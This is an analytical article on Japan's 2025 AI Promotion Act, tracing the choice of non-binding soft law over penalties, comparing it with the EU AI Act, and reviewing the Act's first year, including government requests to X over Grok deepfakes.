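# Japan's 2025 AI Promotion Act and its choice of soft law over binding regulation

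## How Japan decided against binding AI rules, 2023 to May 2025

The AI Promotion Act is Japan's first law specifically on artificial intelligence. The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed it on 28 May 2025. It contains no penalties. On 27 November 2026, a government working group presented an outline of a bill that would add duties and penalties for providers of the most capable AI.

The Act's full title, as Japanese Law Translation (2025) renders it in English, refers to promoting the research, development and use of AI-related technology. The Act does promote AI, as its title says, but for about a year before the government drafted the bill, policymakers in Tokyo were seriously considering a binding law for the largest AI developers.

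Soft law consists of guidelines, principles and official requests that companies can ignore without legal penalty. Hard law imposes duties that the state can enforce through orders, fines or other penalties. Administrative guidance is a long-standing form of soft law in Japan, in which ministries steer companies through non-binding recommendations. The Administrative Procedure Act forbids officials from punishing a company that declines to follow this guidance, but a company that needs a licence from the same ministry may still feel pressure to comply. Sector laws are existing binding laws for fields such as privacy, copyright, medicine or finance, and they also apply to the use of AI.

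### The voluntary system and the binding draft

Japan already had a voluntary system by the spring of 2024. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida had launched the Hiroshima AI Process at the G7 summit in May 2023, and that December the G7 leaders approved its guiding principles for everyone involved with AI and its code of conduct for developers of advanced systems. Each country could apply these through legislation or self-regulation, as the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) noted in its April 2024 white paper, *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024*, and Japan chose guidelines.

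Two ministries published the AI Guidelines for Business the same month. The guidelines address companies that develop, provide or use AI, and are based on ten principles: human-centredness, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency, accountability, education, fair competition and innovation. They set goals and leave companies to work out how to meet them. In February 2024 the government had set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI), a public body that works on methods for evaluating AI models.

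Some people close to the LDP thought this was not enough. In February 2024 five members of a working group under the party's AI project team, four practising lawyers and a law professor, proposed a draft statute. Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute, in *Publishing of a working draft of a "Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI"* (2024), described it as a private proposal. However, Reuters, in *Japan's ruling party pushes for AI legislation within 2024, Nikkei reports*, relayed a newspaper report that the party itself wanted a law by the end of the year, with penal provisions for companies such as OpenAI.

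The draft, Tonomura, Okada and colleagues' *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (2024), covered few companies. The state would designate developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run, above a certain scale or with certain purposes. A designated developer would have to:

- test its models for safety in especially risky areas, both in-house and through outsiders;
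- share information about risks with other companies and the government;
- invest in cybersecurity to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
- help third parties find and report vulnerabilities;
- adopt a way of telling users that generative AI is in use;
- publish what its AI can and cannot do;
- carry out research on the risks its AI poses to society.

These were seven of the eight commitments that fifteen AI companies had already made voluntarily in the United States. Under this approach, called co-regulation, the statute would state the commitments in general terms, and companies or industry bodies would write the detailed standards. Japan already used a version of co-regulation for digital platforms.

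The draft's enforcement provisions broke with Japanese practice on AI. Developers would report regularly to the government or to a body such as AISI. The government would review the reports, publish its findings and in some cases demand corrections. After a breach or an incident, it could require further information and inspect premises. Developers that broke a duty or an order would face financial surcharges or criminal penalties. The draft left open the amounts, how to measure "scale", and whether to cover only models used in services offered in Japan.

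Their case for compulsion was mostly about information. In one scenario, a company from a country outside the Hiroshima AI Process launches a powerful model in Japan, and the government knows nothing about its training data or security. In the other, something goes wrong with an American or European model, and the developer responds first to the regulators with legal powers over it, so Tokyo gets the details late and the damage spreads. Voluntary cooperation in normal times would help little in either case.

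The LDP's project team took up a softened version. The party's white paper kept voluntary guidelines as the basis of Japanese policy and recommended that the government create a minimal legal framework for models that pose extremely large risks.

### The question stays open, then narrows

Officials took the request seriously. In May 2024 the government's AI Strategy Team observed in *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (2024), a paper on how to approach AI rules, that the EU and the United States both placed some legal duties on developers of the largest models and that Japan had nothing comparable. The team sorted companies by risk and by role. Low-risk developers and users could stay under guidelines, and sector laws already covered risky uses such as medical devices and self-driving cars. For developers of high-impact models, the team thought the government should examine whether to supplement the guidelines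 with a statute. If so, it favoured something close to the February draft, with the basic duties in law and the details in standards written jointly by officials and industry.

The AI Strategy Team also recorded objections to binding rules, without deciding for or against them. Such rules cost money to follow and may deter companies. They are hard to enforce online against foreign developers who ignore them. Regulators who cannot see how the technology works may also end up depending on the companies they regulate.

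In July 2024 the government created an AI study group under the AI Strategy Council, its expert advisory panel, to consider, among other things, whether Japan needed legislation. Yutaka Matsuo, an engineering professor at the University of Tokyo, chaired both bodies. The study group first met on 2 August and heard from fifteen companies, scholars and public bodies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, the telecoms company NTT and the city of Kobe. Three of the five people who wrote the binding draft sat on the two panels, so the panels almost certainly knew about the alternative.

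The AI Strategy Council and AI study group published their interim report, *中間とりまとめ* (2025), on 4 February 2025. It does not directly answer the February 2024 draft, and it omits the proposal for legal duties on developers of large models. The panels instead wanted the government to collect safety information about models that many people use every day.

### The reasoning of the interim report

Some steps in the panels' argument are reasons against broad regulation of AI across the economy, but fewer of them apply to penalties for a handful of developers.

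AI development and use were low in Japan. In the survey the panels cited, 9.1 percent of people in Japan used generative AI, compared with 56.3 percent in China, 46.3 percent in the United States and 34.6 percent in Germany. Among companies, the figure was 46.8 percent in Japan and above 84 percent in both the United States and China. In its one-page case for the bill, *AI法案 概要*, the Cabinet Office added that private AI investment in 2023 was about $0.7 billion in Japan, twelfth in the world, compared with about $67.2 billion in the United States.

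These numbers are a decent argument for subsidies, computing centres and training, but they offer little evidence for or against penalties. Japan fell behind while it had no binding law aimed at AI, so such a law cannot have been the cause. At most, one can argue that penalties would have put Japan further behind.

In a KPMG survey of 17 countries, 13 percent of Japanese respondents thought current rules were enough to make AI safe to use, the lowest share in any country, and 77 percent thought AI needed regulation. The panels described the 77 percent as middling among the 17 countries, but the Cabinet Office's one-page case shows only four countries, among which Japan has the highest share. In another survey the panels cited, 66 percent of 4,000 respondents wanted the government to strengthen legal measures against the criminal use of AI, the most common request.

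This seems to support hard law. The government used it as a reason to pass a law of some kind, arguing that worried people do not adopt AI. A poll that officials cited while drafting the bill gives that argument some support. About 70 percent of people who had never used AI felt more anxiety than hope about it, while about 80 percent of users felt more hope. But if the aim is to reassure people, it's not obvious why a law without sanctions would do so better than one with them.

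The strongest step in the case against binding rules is the claim that existing sector laws were sufficient. The panels listed fourteen kinds of risk and identified relevant laws for all but one. The exception was the possibility that humans lose control of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. Prosecutors had already used the criminal code against a person who put celebrities' faces into pornographic videos, one who wrote a computer virus with generative AI, and one who used it to invent a female character to defraud people.

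An earlier version of the table had a second blank, for harm from people's relationships with AI, such as a user who becomes absorbed in conversations with a chatbot and takes their own life. During the public consultation, an individual suggested the Basic Act on Suicide Prevention, and the secretariat added it. That act is a framework for public prevention policy and contains no safety rules for chatbots. A law can therefore appear in the table because it touches on the subject, even if it would not prevent the harm.

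At most, the table supports relying on existing hard law instead of writing a broad new code. Many of the laws in it carry penalties. Most of the criminal provisions apply to the person who misuses a model rather than the company that built it, whereas the February 2024 draft was about those companies.

The panels cited fast technical change as a reason to avoid binding rules. They argued that a rule with penalties must define precisely what it covers, and that working out the definition takes time. Ministries can change guidelines quickly, and they had updated the AI Guidelines for Business within seven months. The panels also doubted the usual way of deciding which models to cover, which was by training compute, the number of calculations (FLOP) used to train a model. The EU's AI Act set a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and a 2023 American executive order set one of 10²⁶, but capable models were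 appearing that did not depend on scale.

All this is a good reason to keep technical detail out of a statute. Co-regulation would also have kept it out, while attaching penalties to general duties.

The panels' second argument concerned penalties directly. They wrote that Japanese companies take legal compliance seriously and might hold back from new research and services more than a rule required. They did not estimate the size of this effect. JEITA, the electronics industry association, objected to the premise because foreign companies supply much of the generative AI that people in Japan use. Elsewhere in the same report, the panels acknowledged that foreign providers are harder to bring into compliance and wrote that Japan should consider rules that clearly cover them.

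Japanese companies want to sell abroad and Japanese users want foreign services, so the panels wanted domestic rules to fit with international ones. For most of 2024 this was, if anything, a reason to impose duties on large developers, since both the EU and the United States had them. Then the United States revoked its executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, three days before the consultation closed. Microsoft pointed this out in its comments, and the panels changed their text. The Hiroshima AI Process is compatible with either binding rules or soft law, because it leaves the choice of instrument to each country.

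The panels concluded that the state should respect companies' initiative and legislate only for problems it cannot expect voluntary efforts to deal with. They said any such law should protect interests that really need protection, draw clear lines, avoid favouring one technology over another and be manageable for start-ups. For AI that causes, or is likely to cause, serious harm to life, property, public safety or national security, they said the government should judge the need for regulation by the gravity of the risk.

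This test is reasonable, but the panels did not say what would count as evidence that voluntary effort had failed. They did recognize that applying the test requires information that companies mostly hold, so they recommended a statutory basis for government investigations and for asking companies at home and abroad to cooperate, but without sanctions. They argued that simply writing a duty into law would have some effect on companies wherever they were. That seems plausible for compliance-minded Japanese firms, but it was a guess for foreign developers that answer to other regulators, and the choice of no penalties rests mainly on that guess.

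### What the public wanted

The government consulted on a draft of the interim report from 27 December 2024 to 23 January 2025. According to the secretariat's summary, *「中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見募集結果* (2025), 1,868 individuals submitted 4,217 comments and 38 companies and other organisations submitted 340, for a total of 4,557. Respondents were self-selected, so the totals do not measure public opinion.

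Individuals wrote mainly about copyright, deepfakes and false information. Many said that existing laws and guidelines were inadequate and called for regulation with penalties. They wanted developers to disclose training data and wanted watermarks or similar measures against fake pornography. They also complained that the government had not heard from the people whose work AI companies train on, and no association of artists or writers was among the fifteen witnesses. The panels had left copyright to other parts of government, so their report largely left out one of the most common complaints.

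Organisations worried about burdens and asked for restraint in investigations and certification, clear definitions, and consistency with rules abroad. Foreign companies were wary of any requirement to disclose training data. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business group, took the position closest to the Act's eventual design. It argued that penalties could discourage innovation and that the law should rely on statutory responsibilities instead.

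Business opinion was divided, however. SoftBank warned that some foreign companies would weigh the risk of penalties against the profits and operate in grey areas, and it asked for the same regulation inside and outside Japan. JEITA thought any new system should focus on the two risks that no law then covered.

The individuals who demanded penalties wanted binding law aimed at AI. In response, the secretariat added a passage on what future non-binding government guidelines might cover, such as reducing inappropriate outputs and making training data suitably transparent. It also added the examples of prosecutions under existing law.

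### Why pass a statute at all

The Cabinet Office had to explain to the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which checks government bills for legal soundness, why it wanted an AI law in addition to guidelines and sector laws. The office's first briefing paper, *内閣法制局御説明資料* (2024), dates from November 2024, a month before the public consultation opened. The paper already describes the bill's basic design, a promotion law with a national strategy and a headquarters to run it.

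The January 2025 version of the Cabinet Office's *内閣法制局御説明資料* explains more fully why officials wanted a new law. Japan's basic law on science and innovation covered research, and its basic law on digital society covered the use of information, but AI moves from laboratory to market so fast that officials wanted a single policy covering both. Neither law dealt with national security. A new headquarters also needed a statute to make clear that it was in charge of AI policy and could ask ministries and public bodies for documents and help. The officials used a 2014 law on promoting health and medical research as their model.

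These arguments are about how to organise the government and barely address the regulation of companies. The Cabinet Office reasoned that existing international norms did not oblige states to impose binding rules on their people, so a bill that gave non-binding guidelines as its example of a response raised no particular problem. This is legally correct and shows that Japan was free to choose soft law, but it does not address whether soft law was the better choice.

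The bill included a review clause under which the government would consider further measures, including legislation, if risks not yet visible emerged or seemed about to.

### The bill in the Diet

The cabinet submitted the bill to the House of Representatives on 28 February 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development*. The governing coalition had lost its majority in that chamber the previous October and could not pass the bill there alone. In making its case to the Diet, the government said that Japan lagged in AI and that its people were uneasy about the technology. It presented the new law as an addition to the criminal code and the sector laws. *AI法の概要*, the Prime Minister's Office's summary of the Act as passed, still called the law a model for the world and repeated the aim of making Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use AI.

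Lawmakers expressed their reservations in supplementary resolutions, which set out how the Diet expects the government to apply a law but have no legal force. The lower house's Cabinet Committee adopted its resolution, *法律案に対する附帯決議* (2025), on 24 April. It made respect for human dignity a precondition of developing and using AI, and called for research on AI alignment, meaning work to make AI act in line with human ethics, values and purposes. The committee also told the government to give full weight to the benefits of adopting AI as well as to minimising risk, which is close to the bill's outlook. It asked for AI education and for home-grown services built on Japanese language models. The upper house's resolution, *法律案に対する附帯決議*, opens with the same points on dignity, alignment and benefits.

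The Cabinet Committee was most specific about deepfake pornography, especially when it uses images of children. It asked for strict enforcement of existing laws, protection for victims and more pressure on website operators to delete illegal material. It also asked the government to study how to make these measures more effective and to act on the findings. The item targets the people who make and host the images and includes no requirements for the companies that develop the models.

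## What the Act of May 2025 says, and how it differs from the EU AI Act

Most of the Act's 28 articles give tasks to the government rather than to companies. Japan promulgated the Act on 4 June 2025 as Act No. 53 of that year, and most provisions took effect the same day. The chapters on the AI Basic Plan and the AI Strategy Headquarters took effect on 1 September 2025, which the Cabinet Office counts as the date of full entry into force.

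The Act's purpose, under Article 1, is to improve people's lives and develop the economy by promoting AI research and use. Article 2 defines AI by its function, as technology that substitutes for human cognition, inference and judgement, along with the information systems that use it. In its January 2025 briefing paper, the Cabinet Office wrote that it mainly had general-purpose AI in mind, but the definition is broad enough to include a spam filter.

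Under the basic principles in Article 3, Japan should keep its own ability to develop AI and make its AI industry more competitive, partly for national security. Policy should run from basic research through to everyday use, and Japan should try to lead international cooperation. Only one principle is about harm. Because AI can facilitate crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement, it requires transparency and "other necessary measures", but it doesn't specify who must take them. The Cabinet Office's examples, none of which appears in the Act, were watermarks on AI output, safeguards against training on personal data, and explaining to the people concerned how developers collect data.

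### The government's side

The Prime Minister chairs the AI Strategy Headquarters, with the Chief Cabinet Secretary and the minister for AI strategy as deputies and every other minister as a member. The Headquarters drafts the AI Basic Plan, promotes its implementation and coordinates important AI policy across ministries.

The Headquarters has modest formal power over ministries. Under Article 25, it can request documents, opinions, explanations and other cooperation from the heads of ministries, local governments and public bodies, but the Act does not let it order a ministry to change a rule. This probably matters little in practice, since the ministers sit on the Headquarters and the Basic Plan becomes a cabinet decision. The Headquarters can also ask anyone else for help when it considers this particularly necessary. Officials wrote that provision with expert hearings in mind. The Japanese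 text uses a softer verb for these requests (依頼する, to ask a favour of someone) than for requests to public bodies (求める).

Article 18 requires the government to adopt an AI Basic Plan containing its overall policy and the measures it will take. The Headquarters drafts the plan, and the Prime Minister submits it to the cabinet and publishes the result without delay. The Act sets no interval for updating the plan.

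Article 13 requires the state to issue guidelines that follow the purport of international norms, but nobody is legally required to follow the guidelines. The Cabinet Office's main example of such norms was the Hiroshima AI Process, which gives the G7's voluntary principles some basis in a Japanese statute. Other articles commit the state to supporting research, sharing computing facilities and datasets, training specialists and educating the public.

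Lawyers disagree about how much the Act changed. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* describes a significant transition from guidelines to a formal legislative framework. White & Case's *日本初の「AI法」が成立* (2026) treats the Act as no major departure from earlier policy. For companies, White & Case's view seems more accurate, because most of the changes are within the government.

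### Article 7: the duty to cooperate

National and local governments are responsible for making and carrying out AI policy. Universities and research institutes are to "endeavor" to do research, train people and cooperate with that policy. Citizens are to endeavor to take an interest in AI and to cooperate with the policy too.

The wording for businesses is stronger. Under Article 7, they should endeavour to use AI actively and, in the official English translation, "must cooperate" with national and local government measures. Future of Privacy Forum mistakenly describes the duty to cooperate as a duty to "endeavor to cooperate".

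The duty applies to anyone who intends to develop or provide AI products or services, or to use AI in business. A shop that answers customers' emails with a chatbot has the same duty as the company that trained the model. The Cabinet Office justified the stronger wording on the grounds that businesses help bring research into everyday use, which is an argument about promotion rather than safety.

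The Act doesn't define "cooperate". In *日本のAI法制*, One Asia Lawyers Group (2026) advises companies to decide in advance which department will deal with government surveys and interviews. It seems sensible to read the duty as covering surveys, since they are among the state's measures under the Act. It is less clear whether the duty extends to handing over particular documents, and the Act has no procedure for settling this, because a breach carries no penalty.

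### Article 16: investigation and guidance

Article 16 gives the state the following tasks:

- collect information on trends in AI development and use, in Japan and abroad;
- analyse cases in which AI has infringed people's rights or interests because someone developed or used it for wrongful purposes or by inappropriate methods;
- consider countermeasures and carry out other research;
- on the basis of the results, give guidance, advice and information to research institutes, businesses and others, or take "other necessary measures".

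One Asia Lawyers Group points out that, in the Japanese wording, the state is to take the last step and is not merely allowed to. So officials who find a problem are supposed to act on it.

The second task concerns harm that has already happened. If no harm has occurred, officials can assess a new model's safety only through the general task of following trends. The Cabinet Office's example of how to do this was questionnaires.

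Article 16 does not empower the government to compel documents, inspect premises, order a correction or suspend a service. The phrase "other necessary measures" cannot confer these powers, because Japanese officials need explicit statutory authority to impose duties on private parties. In its resolution, the lower house committee also asked the government to protect trade secrets and avoid excessive burdens when it investigates.

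### Can the government name a company that refuses?

Commentators mention publicity more than any other sanction. In January 2025, Jiji Press reported in *悪質事業者名を公表 AI法案、罰則見送り*, citing unnamed officials, that the bill would let the state investigate malicious cases and publish the names of the businesses involved, but would not include penalties or improvement orders. Future of Privacy Forum and One Asia Lawyers Group both repeat this and attribute it to the press.

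The text does not explicitly give the government the power to name companies. The Cabinet Office's explanation of Article 16 that same month mentioned public warnings about cases that might infringe people's rights, but not naming companies. To publish a name, the government would have to rely on its task of providing information or on "other necessary measures".

What those words permit probably depends on the reason for publishing. Warning users that a particular service leaks their data provides information and should be lawful. Naming a company to punish it for ignoring advice is more doubtful, because of the ban on penalising companies that decline administrative guidance. Japanese lawmakers can write naming into a statute as a sanction. The Equal Employment Opportunity Act, for example, expressly allows the labour minister to publish that an employer has ignored a recommendation.

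The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that naming companies publicly could be a powerful deterrent because Japanese business culture values reputation highly. This is plausible for a domestic bank or electronics maker, but less so for a foreign AI developer with most of its customers outside Japan.

### Foreign companies and the review clause

The Act has no clause on companies abroad. According to One Asia Lawyers Group, the minister in charge told the lower house on 8 April 2025 that it would apply to foreign businesses that direct their activities at people or companies in Japan, for instance by developing or using AI in Japanese. The guidelines that the government later issued under Article 13 also include overseas businesses. The Act's application to foreign companies therefore depends on interpretation. A foreign developer has the same unenforceable duty to cooperate as a Japanese one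 and does not have to appoint a representative in Japan.

The review clause, Supplementary Article 2, requires the government to examine how the Act is working, taking account of international trends and social and economic change, and to take further measures if it finds them necessary. The clause sets no deadline for doing so.

The January 2025 draft tied the review to the emergence of new risks, but the clause the Diet passed does not. The government can therefore reopen the Act without first showing that a new risk exists, but a new risk doesn't automatically start a review. The lower house committee included a similar condition in its non-binding resolution, which says the government should consider regulation graded by risk if new risks emerge that existing laws and guidelines cannot easily handle.

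### The EU AI Act in December 2026

The EU AI Act works largely like product-safety law. It sets conditions for putting AI on the EU market that get stricter as the risk rises. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The EU amended it in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

**Banned practices.** Since February 2025 the EU has banned social scoring, seriously harmful manipulation, the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and most emotion recognition at work and in schools, among other practices. The Omnibus added bans on AI that generates child sexual abuse material and AI that generates realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, both of which took effect on 2 December 2026 (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026).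 A provider breaks these bans by marketing a system that is intended to generate such material, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly generates it and lacks reasonable safeguards.

High-risk systems under the EU Act include AI for hiring, credit scoring, education and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts. Providers will have to manage risks, check their data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and show conformity before marketing a system. The EU has postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. The EU's stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Commission had wanted to tie the dates to that readiness,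 but lawmakers chose fixed dates, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The EU did not postpone the general transparency duties, which have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot, and must mark AI-generated content in machine-readable form. Generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marking.

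Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. There are some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of models released before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The EU AI Act places stricter duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold, and the provider of a model above it can argue that the model is an exception. Providers of models in this group must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

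**Enforcement and fines.** National authorities enforce most of the EU AI Act, but only the Commission, through its AI Office, supervises the duties on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require changes, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and impose fines. The Omnibus left these powers in place, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a larger enforcement role for the AI Office among the Omnibus's main changes.

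The EU AI Act's highest fines, for banned practices, are €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for providers of general-purpose models is €15 million or 3 percent, whichever is higher.

| | Japan's AI Promotion Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Promote AI research and use, for the benefit of people's lives and the economy | Protect health, safety and fundamental rights, while supporting innovation |
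| Scope | All AI, with no risk classes or compute threshold; foreign companies by interpretation | AI on the EU market or with output used there, graded by risk; foreign companies by express provision |
| Duties on companies | Endeavour to use AI; cooperate with government measures | Avoid banned practices; meet duties on transparency, general-purpose models and, from December 2027, high-risk systems |
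| Enforcement | Information gathering, guidance and advice | Information demands, model evaluations, corrective measures, market withdrawal and fines |
| Maximum penalty | None | €35 million or 7% of turnover; €15 million or 3% for providers of general-purpose models |

### One company under both laws

Suppose a company with a worldwide annual turnover of €10 billion releases a general-purpose model in both the EU and Japan in late 2026. The model was trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Officials in Brussels and Tokyo ask for the model's safety test results, and the company ignores both requests.

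In the EU the case could go like this:

1. The model used twice the threshold amount of compute, so the law presumes systemic risk. The company has to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will.
2. The Commission sends a formal request for information under Article 91. The request has to give its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The AI Office may hold talks with the company first.
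3. The deadline passes. Failing to comply with the request is itself grounds for a fine under Article 101, even if the model turns out to be safe.
4. Because it lacks the information it needs, the Commission can also evaluate the model itself and demand access to it, including to source code. Refusing access is another ground for a fine.
5. If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model's availability or have the company withdraw it.

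Three percent of €10 billion is €300 million, which is above €15 million, so the maximum fine is €300 million. The actual fine could be much lower, since the Commission must weigh the gravity and duration of the breach and keep the amount proportionate. Before fining the company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and hear its reply. The company can challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice.

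In Japan the amount of compute makes no legal difference. The company serves Japanese customers, so on the minister's reading it has to cooperate under Article 7. The Cabinet Office can repeat its request, point to that duty and offer guidance. It can also gather information elsewhere, for instance by having experts test the public version of the model. If it finds evidence of danger, it can warn the public and perhaps name the company. The Act imposes no fines, and the company can go on selling the model.

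Other Japanese laws would apply if the model leaked personal data or helped someone commit fraud, but withholding test results is not in itself an offence under privacy or fraud law. This situation is close to one of the scenarios behind the binding draft of February 2024.

### "Innovation-first" and "regulation-first"

Commentators often describe Japan's approach as innovation-first and the EU's as regulation-first. The Future of Privacy Forum, for instance, calls the Japanese Act an "innovation-first" blueprint and the EU's law precautionary. These labels describe the two statutes reasonably well, but they are less accurate for all the law a company faces in each place.

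Japan's sector laws apply alongside the Act, and some have substantial penalties. When the Act passed, a company that defied an order from Japan's privacy regulator already faced a fine of up to 100 million yen under the Act on the Protection of Personal Information, whether or not it used AI. A manufacturer of diagnostic software that counts as a medical device has to meet medical-device rules in both Japan and Europe.

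The EU, meanwhile, has loosened parts of its law. Besides postponing the high-risk duties, the Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI intended only for convenience or efficiency. Companies now only have to take measures to help their staff learn about AI, rather than ensure that they know enough. Some concessions for small businesses now also apply to somewhat larger ones. But the Omnibus also made the law stricter in other ways, by adding bans and giving the AI Office a larger role.

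Most of this easing concerns companies that build or use AI for particular purposes, such as hiring or medical devices. For them, the two systems are closer than they looked in May 2025, at least until December 2027. The gap has widened for developers of the largest models, because the EU's enforcement powers over them took effect on schedule in August 2026 and Japan's Act contains nothing comparable.

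The Future of Privacy Forum groups South Korea's AI law with Japan's as part of an innovation-first trend in the region. South Korea's law nevertheless allows corrective orders and fines, so promoting AI evidently doesn't rule out penalties. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $21,000, which is negligible for a company with a turnover of €10 billion.

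## The Act's first year in force, September 2025 to September 2026

The AI Strategy Headquarters first met on 12 September 2025, eleven days after the Act came fully into force. Minoru Kiuchi, then the minister for AI strategy, presented a rough outline of the AI Basic Plan. A week later, a new panel of sixteen experts began discussing the outline, according to minutes from the Cabinet Office. Yutaka Matsuo, who had chaired the two panels behind the Act, also chaired this one.

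### The first plan and the guidelines

Sources give different dates for the first AI Basic Plan because two bodies approved it. The Headquarters approved the draft on 19 December 2025, and the cabinet adopted the plan on 23 December. The Cabinet Office gives the later date in *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026). The Headquarters did not change the draft. Its meeting lasted ten minutes, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes, so officials and the expert panel had evidently settled the content beforehand.

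The plan mainly aimed to get people to use AI. In slides from November 2025, the Cabinet Office had called not using AI the greatest risk. The cabinet warned that Japan was falling behind even countries with smaller economies, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI* (2025). The government would start with its own staff, giving 180,000 public employees access to a generative AI platform called GENAI. It also planned to roughly double the staff of AISI, using Britain's AI Security Institute as the benchmark.

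On 19 December the Headquarters also adopted the guidelines that Article 13 requires. They address everyone who develops or uses AI, including the state and ordinary citizens. Their ten principles are nearly identical to those in the AI Guidelines for Business of 2024. Under the guidelines, businesses and research institutes should set up internal AI governance, be transparent enough to earn the trust of those affected, use technical means to make AI safe, and show consideration for the people and companies that hold the data.

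At the expert panel's first meeting, Naoto Ikegai, a law professor at Hitotsubashi University, had asked for a concrete code of conduct for developers of foundation models that meet certain criteria, drawing on the Hiroshima AI Process and the EU's code of practice. The Cabinet Office's summary of the guidelines lists no such code. It puts all businesses in one group, so a hospital that buys a chatbot comes under the same headings as a company that trains a frontier model.

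### What changed in the second plan

According to the Cabinet Office, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi ordered a fuller plan at the same meeting and asked for investment targets, regulatory reform, training and a data strategy by the summer. The cabinet adopted the second plan on 14 July 2026.

In December 2025 the government's main message was to try AI. By July 2026 officials thought that large companies were already using it for individual tasks, but that few organisations had changed how they work, and that smaller firms and the regions were behind. The new goal was "AI transformation", in which organisations redesign their work and decision-making around AI. The government concentrated on AI for particular industries and on robots, where it thought Japan's factory and workplace data gave the country an advantage. It also adopted the goal of "AI sovereignty", or not depending too much on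 any one country or company.

The second plan also puts more emphasis on risk, mostly because of AI agents that plan and carry out tasks on their own. The cabinet was especially concerned that such agents could find vulnerabilities and run cyberattacks without human help. It responded with a cybersecurity package called Project YATA-Shield. Under the package, the government would use advanced models to look for weaknesses in its own critical systems, and AISI would evaluate what models can do in cyberattacks. Less than a year after the Act had come fully into force, the cabinet also promised to use Article 16 more nimbly and to keep reviewing the Act.

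Officials gave the public less than a week to comment on the draft. The Japan Association of New Economy, the business group that had argued against penalties while the government was preparing the Act, complained about the short deadline. In its comments of June 2026, the association still wanted policy to be based on voluntary guidelines. But it also asked the government to reduce the liability of companies that follow them, arguing that companies otherwise have no incentive to comply with soft law. This is a significant concession from a supporter of soft law, and it is hard to reconcile with the panels' view in 2025 that Japanese companies would comply without penalties.

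### How the government used Article 16

Article 16 provides for gathering information, analysing harm and giving companies guidance. The Cabinet Office started two studies under this article before the Headquarters existed, then presented the results at the Headquarters' first meeting.

One study covered AI that generates sexual deepfakes. Officials examined about fifty web apps reputed to make them and found that only a few still could. Cloud providers had shut off the others or told their operators to disable the function, because the apps broke the providers' terms of use. Downloadable software was harder to control, because nobody can switch off a program that is already on someone's computer. The Cabinet Office counted more than 10,000 image and video programs online, at least some of which could make sexual deepfakes, and instructions were circulating that made them easy enough for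 secondary school pupils to use. A non-profit that supports victims told officials that the targets were shifting from celebrities to ordinary people. It saw more cases in March and April, probably because people were misusing school graduation albums.

Officials obtained this useful information without the power to compel anyone. However, the web apps disappeared because private companies enforced their contracts. For the downloadable programs, the Cabinet Office promised only to keep monitoring and to consider measures with other ministries.

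The other study looked at AI in hiring and personnel management. Officials interviewed several leading developers, who described measures to keep their systems fair and transparent. They also interviewed several companies using such systems, which said people made the final decisions. In a 2025 survey cited in the study, 22 percent of job-seekers in their early twenties had been interviewed by an AI. The Cabinet Office found no major problems but noted that many newer suppliers were entering the market and might take less care. A regulator would most want to hear from those suppliers, but a few voluntary interviews with market leaders reveal little about them.

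The best-documented request to a company in the Act's first year concerned Grok, the AI service that Elon Musk's xAI provides on the social network X. In January 2026 users were posting many sexualised images of real people that they had made with Grok. The Cabinet Office asked X to make immediate improvements and report how it would deal with the problem. Officials also sent written questions about how X prevents AI images from violating people's privacy and rights over their likeness, as Invezz reported in *X faces fresh Japan scrutiny as Grok deepfake concerns spread worldwide* (2026).

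On 16 January Kimi Onoda, by then the minister for AI strategy, said X had not responded. She said the government would examine every option, "including legal measures", if the situation did not improve, according to Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026). A Kyodo report carried by Bernama (2026) added that the government might issue guidance based on the Act.

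The request to X seems to have been ordinary administrative guidance, with formal guidance under Article 16 as the next step. That step would have added little, because X could lawfully have ignored formal guidance too. Any real "legal measures" would have had to come from another law or a new one.

Two days before Onoda spoke, xAI said it had modified Grok to stop users from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing (The Star, *Probe into Grok AI service over inappropriate images*, 2026). By then, authorities in Canada, California, the EU and France were investigating, and Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines had restricted access to Grok. The Japanese request may have added to the pressure, but there is no sign that it was decisive.

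The government had made a similar request to OpenAI in October 2025, asking it not to infringe copyright after people used its video generator Sora 2 to make clips of well-known anime characters. OpenAI had said earlier that month that it would give rights holders more control over the use of their characters, so it's again hard to tell what the request achieved.

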